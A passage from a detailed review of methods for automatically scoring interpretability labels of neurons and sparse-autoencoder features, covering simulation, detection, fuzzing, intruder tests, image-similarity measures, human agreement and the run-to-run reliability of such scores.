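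OpenAI judged most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting, and GPT-4 could not explain many of the interesting ones. A label can also score 0.8 and still be inaccurate. When Huang and colleagues applied their own test to labels from this top group, the average F1 was only 0.56. The violin neuron's label, for example, scores 0.95 on a favourable mixture of excerpts but misses nearly all the words that activate the neuron.

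Bills and colleagues found several ways to raise the scores. They had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, then revise the label based on how strongly those examples activated the neuron. Larger explainers also wrote better labels, although the gains were gradual. Training the network with a different activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each neuron, also raised the scores. Showing the explainer more than five top excerpts made little difference, and adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered the scores.

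*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a polysemantic neuron's label into separate parts and revise them after seeing how the neuron responds. The revised labels produced higher correlations than labels written in a single pass for all three language models tested.

### Why a score might be low

OpenAI offers several explanations for the low scores. A neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short label, perhaps because the neuron is polysemantic. Or it may respond to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Errors by the explainer or the simulator could also lower the score.

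Choi and colleagues show how an explainer can fail. They sampled five labels for one Llama neuron from the same explainer model. The label "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best label, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. If the researchers had sampled only one label, they could easily have judged the neuron uninterpretable.

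Lee and colleagues tested whether the format of the evidence was lowering the explainer's scores. The original format put a number after every token, which made the text long and hard to read, so they tried plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it barely changed (0.121 against 0.124). The original format evidently made the weaker model's explanations worse, but it doesn't account for GPT-4's low scores.

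The simulator may be a bigger problem. In the same study, five of the researchers rated labels for neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. They compared each label with the neuron's activations shown on a website and rated it from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced it. GPT-4's labels received an average rating of about 4.3, but labels for neurons chosen in the same way had an average simulation score of only about 0.22. The simulator was a version of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to use GPT-4.

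The gap probably exists partly because the raters looked mainly at strong activations. Still, they thought the labels described these neurons well, so a score of 0.22 doesn't seem to prove that the neurons are uninterpretable.

There is also evidence that the choice of unit matters. Bills and colleagues searched for mixtures of neurons that would be easier to explain than single neurons:

1. Start with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer.
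2. Have GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations.
3. Keep the simulated activations fixed, and adjust the mixture so that its real activations match them more closely.
4. Write a new label for the adjusted mixture and repeat.

In layer 10, the mixtures found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The same explainer and simulator can therefore produce high scores if the unit is suitable. However, a high score is much less impressive here because the search changes the unit to fit the label. These scores show that the layer's activations contain patterns GPT-4 can describe, but not whether the network uses those mixtures.

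### Sparse-autoencoder features

SAEs also learn mixtures of neurons, but their training doesn't optimize the simulation score, so a high score is better evidence that their features are interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied simulation scoring to features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The features scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers. They still scored higher when only random text was used, although all the scores were much lower.

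The baselines included single entries from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. These entries were no easier to explain than random directions, which fits Elhage and colleagues' argument about layers without a nonlinear step.

The Anthropic team that used the 14-point rubric also reported an automated test in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research series. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote labels and predicted activations from them, and its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. This agrees with the ratings from the team's single human judge, who could have been biased in ways that Claude was not.

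*Towards Monosemanticity* also tested whether labels could predict a unit's effect on the output. Claude saw a label and a token, and had to decide whether the unit makes that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were the ones that the unit promotes most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. Claude had written the labels from the inputs that activate each unit, so the 74% means that for many features, those inputs are related to the tokens the feature promotes. The units came from a language model with only one layer, where features affect the output fairly directly, so the result might be weaker in a deeper model.

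Cost limits the use of this approach. The Anthropic researchers estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. Choi and colleagues used small fine-tuned models to reduce the cost of labelling and scoring to about 4.6 cents per neuron, which still came to about $21,000 for the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced cheaper scores based on yes-or-no judgments. It also found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons. Simulation remains in use, and Transluce, the research lab where Choi and colleagues work, has released a fine-tuned simulator for scoring feature labels.

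### From tokens to patches of an image

Simulation is harder to apply to image models, because an image isn't divided into words that a language model can read. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP as the simulator, since it works on images directly. Labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect did poorly on this test, and the ablation scores for Oikarinen and Weng's own method were more than three times as high.

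In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues stay closer to the original procedure by turning images into text. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model, LLaVA, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. A language model from Google's Gemma family then writes a label based on the captions and activations for five of the images that activate a feature most. In a second call, Gemma is given the label and the captions for five other top images and five random ones, and predicts the activation on each of the 160 patches. As before, the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

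One feature from the study was labeled "green vegetation", with some detail about leaves and grass, and the label scored a correlation of 0.76. But one caption Gemma had read described a patch of cloudy sky with an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than one patch of grass. On the new images, Gemma predicted 8 or 9 for several patches with a real activation of 5, and 0 for others with a real activation of 1 or 2. The label is partly right, since the feature tends to be more active on vegetation, but the correlation doesn't show that the feature is also mildly active on much else.

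To test whether the captions mattered, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them between patches. The average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about −0.01. The captions therefore carry information about the features, but they also leave a lot out. Most of the labels used rather generic words, and a fixed grid can cut an object in half. The researchers acknowledge that a low score can result from a poor caption, label or simulation as well as from an uninterpretable feature.

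### The user study

The 21 people who labelled two of these features and marked the expected activations were also used to check the automated score, though the analysis covered only the 16 who gave usable labels. They saw the images, not the captions, and rated each patch from 0 to 2. Most recognized that one feature responded to branches and the other to water, but they found it much harder to predict the activations. They scored 0.51 on average for branches and 0.63 for water, while Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88 using the same three-point scale.

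Chiaburu and colleagues then compared people's scores with Gemma's, image by image. Six of the 20 images had no activation anywhere, so no correlation could be calculated for them. Across the other 14, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The researchers conclude that their score reflects explanation quality as people perceive it.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that people tend to predict well on the same images as Gemma. The automated score is meant to show which features are more interpretable, and two features are too few to test that, especially when the researchers picked them. Both Gemma and the participants also did better on water than on branches, which could explain part of the correlation. A better test would use a few dozen features with a wide range of automated scores, and check whether people score higher on features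 with higher automated scores.

### Comparing the score with other measures

Chiaburu and colleagues used the automated score to compare three types of SAE, each trained on three image models and three collections of photographs. They scored the 200 most active eligible features in each of the 27 combinations. The last column below averages the nine results for each type.

| Type of SAE | Share of features active on a patch | Range of simulation scores | Average |
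| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.15–0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02–0.16 | 0.08 |
| MP | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 | 0.35 |

These figures are weak evidence against TopK SAEs in general, because neither the Vanilla nor the TopK versions here were sparse in the usual sense. An SAE that keeps 20% of its 12,288 features active uses about 2,450 on every patch, whereas the SAEs in Colin and colleagues' study used 38.

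The SAEs did improve on the image model's own neurons in the only fair comparison, the final layer of DINOv2, where Vanilla features averaged 0.35 on bird photographs and neurons averaged 0.28. In an early layer, the two were almost equal, at about 0.30. But the early-layer average for neurons excluded 181 of the 200 because their real and predicted activations were both 0 on every patch, which left at most 19. The Anthropic team instead scored constant predictions as 0. Such rules can change an average a lot, and readers can't see this effect from the average alone.

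Researchers often judge image SAEs by measures that involve neither labels nor people. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated six of these:

- how accurately the SAE rebuilds the original activations
- what share of its features are active
- how far its features' directions lie from any real activation
- how similar its two most similar features are
- what share of feature pairs are ever active together
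- the monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a feature resemble each other

None of the six correlated with the simulation score above 0.6 in either direction. For example, the SAEs all rebuilt the activations well, but their simulation scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Three pairs of the standard measures did pass 0.6 with each other, so the statement in the paper's abstract that these measures don't correlate with one another is not quite right. In two of those pairs, the relationship was the opposite of the one expected from theory. For instance, SAEs with fewer active features had more similar features, not less similar ones as expected.

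The measures themselves may partly explain the missing correlations. In 23 of the 27 combinations, the share of feature pairs active together was at its maximum of 1, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The monosemanticity score, as Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it, depends strongly on how often a feature is active. A feature that is fully active on 1% of images and inactive on the rest would score about 0.0001 even if those images were identical, because only one pair of images in 10,000 would count towards the average. The MP features look like the worst of the three types by this measure but the best by simulation.

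## Yes-or-no judgments, odd-one-out tests and similarity measures

A judge simulating an SAE feature has to predict an activation for every token, and nearly all of the correct values are zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argue that most of the variation in such a feature comes from whether it is active at all. They therefore test how well a label separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, which requires only yes-or-no answers from the judge.

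### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a language model judge reads a label and five excerpts of 32 tokens each, and marks which excerpts fit the label. Over many rounds, it judges 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. Paulo and colleagues rank the activating excerpts by strength and take ten from each tenth of the ranking, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5.

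In fuzzing, the judge reads excerpts with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marked tokens activate the feature in some excerpts but not in others.

A label can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. For example, a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B was active on the word "is" in certain sentences, and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the judge could see that "is" was such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs appear in all sorts of text, so the judge could learn little from the label about which sentences activate the feature.

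Neither test is good at catching labels that are too broad. Take the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 60 of its 100 activating excerpts contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop", and that the judge makes no mistakes. The scores then depend on the 100 excerpts that don't activate the feature:

| Label | Random excerpts, none containing "stop" | Excerpts with other uses, such as "bus stop" |
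| --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

Fuzzing gives the same figures if the marks in the last column surround the word "stop". With random excerpts, the overly broad label scores the same as the correct one, and only the overly narrow label scores lower. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random text can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context.

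In July 2024, EleutherAI described two possible remedies. One is to take the non-activating excerpts from text that activates a similar feature. The other is to have a language model write ten texts that fit the label and count how many activate the feature. Given the label "stop", the model might write about bus stops, and the feature would stay inactive. When EleutherAI tried this second method on 300 labels, a significant fraction failed to produce activating text, though the model that wrote the texts may have caused some of these failures. This method has the opposite weakness to detection, since every text written for "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the feature and the label would look perfect.

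In EleutherAI's early version of fuzzing, the wrongly marked tokens were in text that did activate the feature, and the judge model almost completely failed to notice the errors. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for it.

### Cost and agreement with simulation

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each. The table includes two versions of simulation because the cheaper one requires the judge's token probabilities.

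| Test | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

With the same judge, the yes-or-no tests are five or six times cheaper than the faster kind of simulation and roughly 30 times cheaper than the slower kind. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's simulation method and EleutherAI's system as the two that dominate current practice, and puts the saving at about 150-fold. That matches EleutherAI's estimate that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The $1,300 figure assumes that Llama does the labelling and scoring. With Claude, the cost would be $8,500 and the saving would be about 24-fold.

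Paulo and colleagues also tried two even cheaper scores. For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers, which are used to measure whether the label is more similar to the activating excerpts than to the others. This costs about $50 per 100,000 features. The surprisal score measures whether putting the label before activating text makes that text easier for a language model to predict.

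They compared the automated scores with each other on 800 labels. To compare them with human judgment, they had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). These are the rank correlations:

| Score | With simulation | With human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
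| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | | 0.60 |

Fuzzing is the closest to simulation because both depend on picking out the right tokens, but their scores can still differ sharply. A label about web addresses that contain search terms scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to recognize that the marked text was part of a web address, while the simulator had to identify which parts of the address activated the feature.

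On this evidence, fuzzing predicts human ratings at least as well as simulation does and costs much less. But the raters judged whether a label fitted the text they were shown, which is close to measuring recall, so their agreement with fuzzing is not evidence that fuzzing can detect a faulty label like "stop".

### What the cheaper tests found

The median Gemma feature scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both, and an untrained SAE scored about 0.55. Larger SAEs scored higher. To test whether neurons do worse than SAE features only because too many neurons are active at once, Paulo and colleagues kept only the most active neurons on each token. The neurons' scores improved but remained well below those of SAE features.

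Labels written from a feature's top examples alone were often too narrow, and labels written from examples of every strength scored better on average. One feature's top examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given examples of every strength, its label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature related to food, the weaker examples led the explainer to write a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored little better than guessing. The label from the top examples scored 0.89 on both tests.

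Some features are hard to describe by the text that activates them but easy to describe by how they change the model's output. One Gemma feature makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and it scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues devised an intervention score for such features. They turn the feature up while Gemma writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that a second language model assigns to the label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test, so some features that do poorly on detection and fuzzing still have a describable effect.

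### Finding the odd one out

A feature may do badly on detection because its label is poor or because it follows no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose therefore evaluated features without labels in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell what activates it, even if that person can't put it into words.

In one intruder test, the judge sees five short excerpts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature being tested. This intruder activates other features, while the other four excerpts all activate the tested feature with similar strength. The active tokens are marked in those four, and about the same number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

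The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and were right 65% of the time on average. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its accuracy on each feature had a correlation of 0.84 with the researchers'. Most other models' scores also tracked the human scores fairly well, but the small Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

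Claude usually scored lower than the humans. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because a judge that did better than people might be using patterns that people can't see. The true agreement is probably higher than 0.84, since each human score is based on only 10 to 20 trials per feature and contains a good deal of random error. But the humans were specialists who had designed the test, and outsiders might do worse.

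Across the same features, human accuracy on the intruder test correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. Bad labels presumably explain some of the disagreement, since the intruder test was designed to work without labels.

In a variation, all five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength. If a feature only indicated whether one thing was present, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and the judge should score about 20%, which is chance. With four excerpts from the strongest tenth of activations and an intruder from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. This suggests that for many features, the weakest activations occur on noticeably different text from the strongest.

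A polysemantic unit can still score well on the basic test. Suppose a unit responds equally often to song titles and train timetables, and the judge recognizes both. Half the time, three of the four real excerpts will be of one kind and one of the other, so the judge has to guess between that one and the intruder. The rest of the time, the real excerpts split four to none or two to two, and only the intruder is unlike all the others. The judge would be right 75% of the time overall. Even a unit with three unrelated meanings would score about 56%. A good score therefore shows that the examples form one or more recognizable groups. It doesn't show that the judge knows where a group ends, since anyone could find the intruder among four uses of "don't stop" while believing that the feature responds to every "stop".

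### How high to set the bar

Researchers must choose a passing score to say what share of units is interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the intruder test on a model that predicts protein structure. In each trial, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long. Four activated the feature and one was the intruder, so the chance level was again 0.20. They tested 141 features, with a median of 42 trials per feature.

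By a standard significance test, 61 of the 141 features (43%) did better than chance. Jedryszek and Crook preferred to require an accuracy of at least 0.5, which only 17 features (12%) reached on the same answers.

With 42 trials, a feature passes a one-sided significance test if the judge is right at least 14 times, or 33% of the time. With 1,000 trials, about 22% is enough. The test only shows whether the judge does better than chance, so researchers can raise the share of "interpretable" features by running more trials. A fixed cutoff avoids this problem, although 0.5 is arbitrary. One feature failed with a score of 0.42, even though it was active on zinc-binding amino acids far more often than chance would explain.

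The result also depends on how long the judge's answer can be. Jedryszek and Crook checked their set-up on 20 features that each respond to a single known amino acid. Claude found the intruder 17% of the time when limited to 16 tokens, slightly worse than guessing, and 97% of the time when allowed 512. Without this check, they might have concluded that the features were uninterpretable.

Most of the features that passed seem to be simple. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than Claude overall (0.363 against 0.343), and 16 of the 17 passing features also passed when the rule replaced Claude as the judge. A feature that responds to one amino acid is interpretable, but these scores are little evidence that Claude recognized anything about a protein's structure or function.

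### Letting an image model compare the pictures

For image models, researchers can replace the participant in a forced-choice task with a program that measures how similar two images are. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this using the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected earlier that year. Their program compares each of the two query images with the unit's nine top examples and picks the query image with the closest single match. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an older image classifier.

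The program's choices agreed most with people's choices in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71. (AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Agreement was worse in later layers, perhaps because units there respond to objects that can look quite different across pictures. Klindt and colleagues called the measure a good first proxy and limited most of their later analysis to an early layer.

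They also scored units by the average similarity of their top five images. Directions based on clusters of activations scored higher than single neurons, but the gap was similar in untrained networks. A set of images can look alike because of something as simple as colour, so a high score doesn't mean the network has learned a concept.

Zimmermann and colleagues got much closer to human judgments in 2024 with DreamSim, a newer similarity model trained on people's own judgments of which images look alike. For each query image, they calculate

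d = average similarity to the most activating reference images − average similarity to the least activating ones

If d₁ belongs to the correct query image and d₂ to the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

The constant α, fitted to 5% of the human data, sets how quickly p approaches 1 as the difference grows. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of query images.

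Across the units that people had already judged, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, compared with about 0.5 with LPIPS. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that random error in those answers would limit even an ideal measure to a correlation of about 0.82. For averages over whole models, the choice of similarity model made almost no difference and all the correlations were about 0.98, so a measure that ranks models well can still be a poor guide to single units.

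They then used the score to predict which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. From each model, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave the usual task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. This is the strongest evidence for any of the similarity measures, because the researchers calculated the scores before anyone saw the units.

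The score shares the weaknesses of the task it imitates. Suppose α is 10, and one query image resembles the top examples enough to give a d₁ of 0.2, while the other has a d₂ of −0.1. Then p is 0.95. For the unit whose least activating images all show corn, p is also 0.95 if the correct query image resembles neither set of references (d₁ = 0) and the other one shows corn (d₂ = −0.3). The score therefore doesn't distinguish between recognizing what activates the unit and ruling out the other image. It would also probably underrate the unit that responds to partly hidden objects, because images of such objects, like a cat behind a sofa and a setting sun, don't look much alike.

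Automated scoring allowed Zimmermann and colleagues to test more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference came from their worst units. In some models, a group of units scored barely above 0.5. In an exploratory test, SAE features in image models scored no better overall than the original units, unlike in the studies of language models. During the training of a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

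Similarity measures have worked less well for text. Paulo and Belrose used a small language model to check whether excerpts that activate a feature resemble each other more than they resemble other excerpts. Except for the strongest activations, the results were close to chance, and their correlation with human accuracy on the intruder test was only 0.48. The model compares whole excerpts, but a feature may depend on a single word.

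### Clarity and polysemanticity

The forced-choice score doesn't distinguish a unit with two clear meanings from one with none. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) measure these problems separately in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They crop a unit's top examples to the relevant part and convert each crop into a list of numbers, by default with DINOv2. Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of crops. To measure polysemanticity, they use a clustering program to divide the crops into two groups, then subtract the similarity between the groups from 1. If half the crops show dogs and half show cars, clarity will be middling and polysemanticity high.

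To check the measures, the researchers had workers on Mechanical Turk rate how clear a set of images was, or say how many themes it contained. The measures' correlations with people's answers were above 0.74. The polysemanticity score was better than the clarity measure at predicting how many themes people saw.

Another group of workers saw three sets of ten images, two from one neuron and one from another, and tried to pick the odd set out. They were right 85.6% of the time, compared with over 97% when the choice was made by computed similarity. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people, though they add that these workers may have been rushing. However, outperforming people is partly a drawback in a measure meant to predict what they will understand, which is also why Paulo and Belrose were glad that Claude did worse than humans.

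Filtering participants also makes the agreement look better than it was. The researchers kept 218 of the 306 sets of answers across the three studies, but only 59 of 108 in the odd-one-out study. One reason for excluding people from that study was that their confidence did not fall as the sets they were judging seemed more similar to them. This criterion removes careless workers, but also people whose judgments don't follow the expected pattern.

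Two measures can each agree with people and still give conflicting results. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more extensively trained and more accurate ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard version, and that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks tended to be less interpretable. This conflicts with the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Zimmermann and colleagues found. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the second-to-last layer, where a better classifier may have units that each respond to a single class, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over nearly the whole network.

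## How far automated scores can be trusted

Researchers usually justify an automated score by showing that it agrees with people. But two measures that agreed with people led to opposite conclusions about whether more accurate image models are easier to interpret. Agreement with people also doesn't show whether a score would be the same on a second run, or whether a judge could get the same score without reading the label.

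### What agreement with people shows

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way of training SAEs and used GPT-5-mini to score the features. The paper checked this judge against three human annotators. For each of 30 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B, an annotator read texts that activate the feature, wrote a label, and decided which of 15 new texts would activate it. GPT-5-mini made the same 450 decisions using labels written by a language model. On average, annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of the decisions.

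The scores for individual features agreed much less well than the decisions did. A feature's score is its share of correct decisions, and the three annotators' scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. The correlations can be this low despite the close match on decisions because most features score near the maximum. GPT-5-mini's average was about 0.92 for these types of SAE, or roughly one mistake in 15 decisions. A 97.3% match leaves about 12 disagreements, each of which changes one feature's score by 0.067. If most features have 14 or 15 correct decisions out of 15, 12 such changes can easily alter their order.

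Chance probably explains little of the 97.3% agreement. Jin and colleagues print one full set of test texts, for a feature labelled as responding to round shapes. Five or six of the 15 texts fit the label, depending on whether "the eleventh round" of a sports series counts. If that set is typical, two judges answering at random in those proportions would agree about 55% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.94. But the other texts are about subjects such as Facebook and football coaches, so they are easy to reject. People and GPT-5-mini could therefore agree on every text even if they had all settled on a label that was somewhat too broad.

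In the second study, *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to represent whole passages of medical text. Five medical experts read feature labels and 30 passages, half of which activated the labeled feature. They rated how likely each passage was to activate it, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.81 with the real activations and were right about 27 of the 30 passages.

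These results look better than they would for typical features, because Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores. In the SAE they describe most fully, 2,379 features had enough text to score, so 60 would be the top 2.5%. The model judge's predictions for that SAE had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the real activations. The passages were also clear cases, because a passage counted as activating only if the feature was among the 20 most active on it, while up to 64 could be active at once.

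Some features may have reached the top 60 by luck, since each automated score came from at most six passages. A judge that ranked three activating and three non-activating passages at random would put the activating ones on top one time in 20, or about 119 times among 2,379 features. The experts' high accuracy suggests that most of the chosen labels were good. However, the 0.81 compares people with the features, not with the model judge. To test the automated score, the researchers would also have needed low-scoring features, to see whether the experts did worse on them.

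Unless researchers sample at random, their choice of features or labels can also raise or lower the correlation between human and automated scores. If all the features score highly, small errors account for most of the differences between scores and the correlation tends to fall, as probably happened in Jin and colleagues' study. The correlation tends to rise when researchers deliberately mix very good and very bad labels.

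Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, the two judges' feature scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. Bouchacourt and Brison compared three small language models, whose predictions for the same labels and passages correlated at 0.49 to 0.83.

### Repeating the test

The researchers behind *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, tested how much scores change when someone reruns the procedure with different but equally reasonable settings. They used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. (Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most are the ones that fit its label.) They varied four things, one at a time:

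- the source of the texts: the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code
- the random draw of ten texts from the feature's top 100
- the explainer, the language model that writes the label
- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

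The variance between features is how much their typical scores differ, and the variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes from run to run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if scores differ between features but each feature gets the same score on every run. It is about 0 if a feature's score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next.

Suppose three features get these scores:

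| Feature | First draw | Second draw, stable case | Second draw, unstable case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The ICC is 0.96 in the stable case and −0.50 in the unstable one. Estimates can be negative if a feature's own scores differ more than the features' averages do. The average score is the same in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not notice that the best feature had become the worst.

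These are the study's ICCs, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text source | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
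| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection scores stayed largely consistent when a different model wrote the label. Simulation and detection scores also changed little when a model reworded the label, but that model also did the scoring, which may have made the scores more stable. Every score was unreliable across random draws. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

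Some of these figures probably reflect how the researchers set up the tests. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 features, independent random draws should move the average by only about 0.02, so something must have changed for all the features at once. Under the printed instructions, the simulator also gives one number per text instead of the usual one per token. A correlation across a few texts is much noisier than one across hundreds of tokens, so the near-zero ICC may not apply to the usual version of the test.

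The fuzzing result is also weak evidence about fuzzing in general. Average fuzzing scores on Pythia-160M were only about 0.53 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, the ICC has little real difference between features to measure. The wrongly marked tokens were apparently in text that activated the feature, as in EleutherAI's early version of fuzzing, where the judge also did badly.

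A feature may follow a clear pattern in one kind of text and not in another, so a low ICC across text sources doesn't always mean the score is at fault. Bouchacourt and Brison's labels, produced from one medical collection, scored 0.44 on that collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. But differences in the text can't easily explain why scores differed between the Pile and C4. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than two random sets of ten would.

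The main conclusion of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is that these four choices together affect scores more than the design of the SAE does. The paper compares three designs and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from design and from each of the four choices. Design accounted for 15% of the variation in one of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 3% or less in the other seven. The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages, but the conclusion is the same.

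Comparisons between designs can still be worthwhile. If one team scores two SAEs with the same texts, explainer and judge, many of the effects apply equally to both, and averaging over hundreds of features removes much of the random error. The instability is a bigger problem when comparing scores from different papers or choosing individual features to study. However, the differences between designs seem to be small. Jin and colleagues trained four types of SAE from five random starting points each, and the average scores all fell between 0.9297 and 0.9311, with margins of up to 0.012.

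### Scoring well without reading the label

A judge can also get a high score from clues unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such clues in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. The main sample was 1,001 test runs covering 500 random features from the language model GPT-2 small.

In these tests, most of the activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the centre token, the ninth. The software marks the strongly activating tokens, so the centre token almost always has a mark. In the other excerpts, it marks positions chosen by a random number generator. But it restarts the generator each time, so the marks always land in the same places, which almost never include the centre.

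Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores both the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating excerpts, was 0.979. The language models that had served as judges averaged 0.838.

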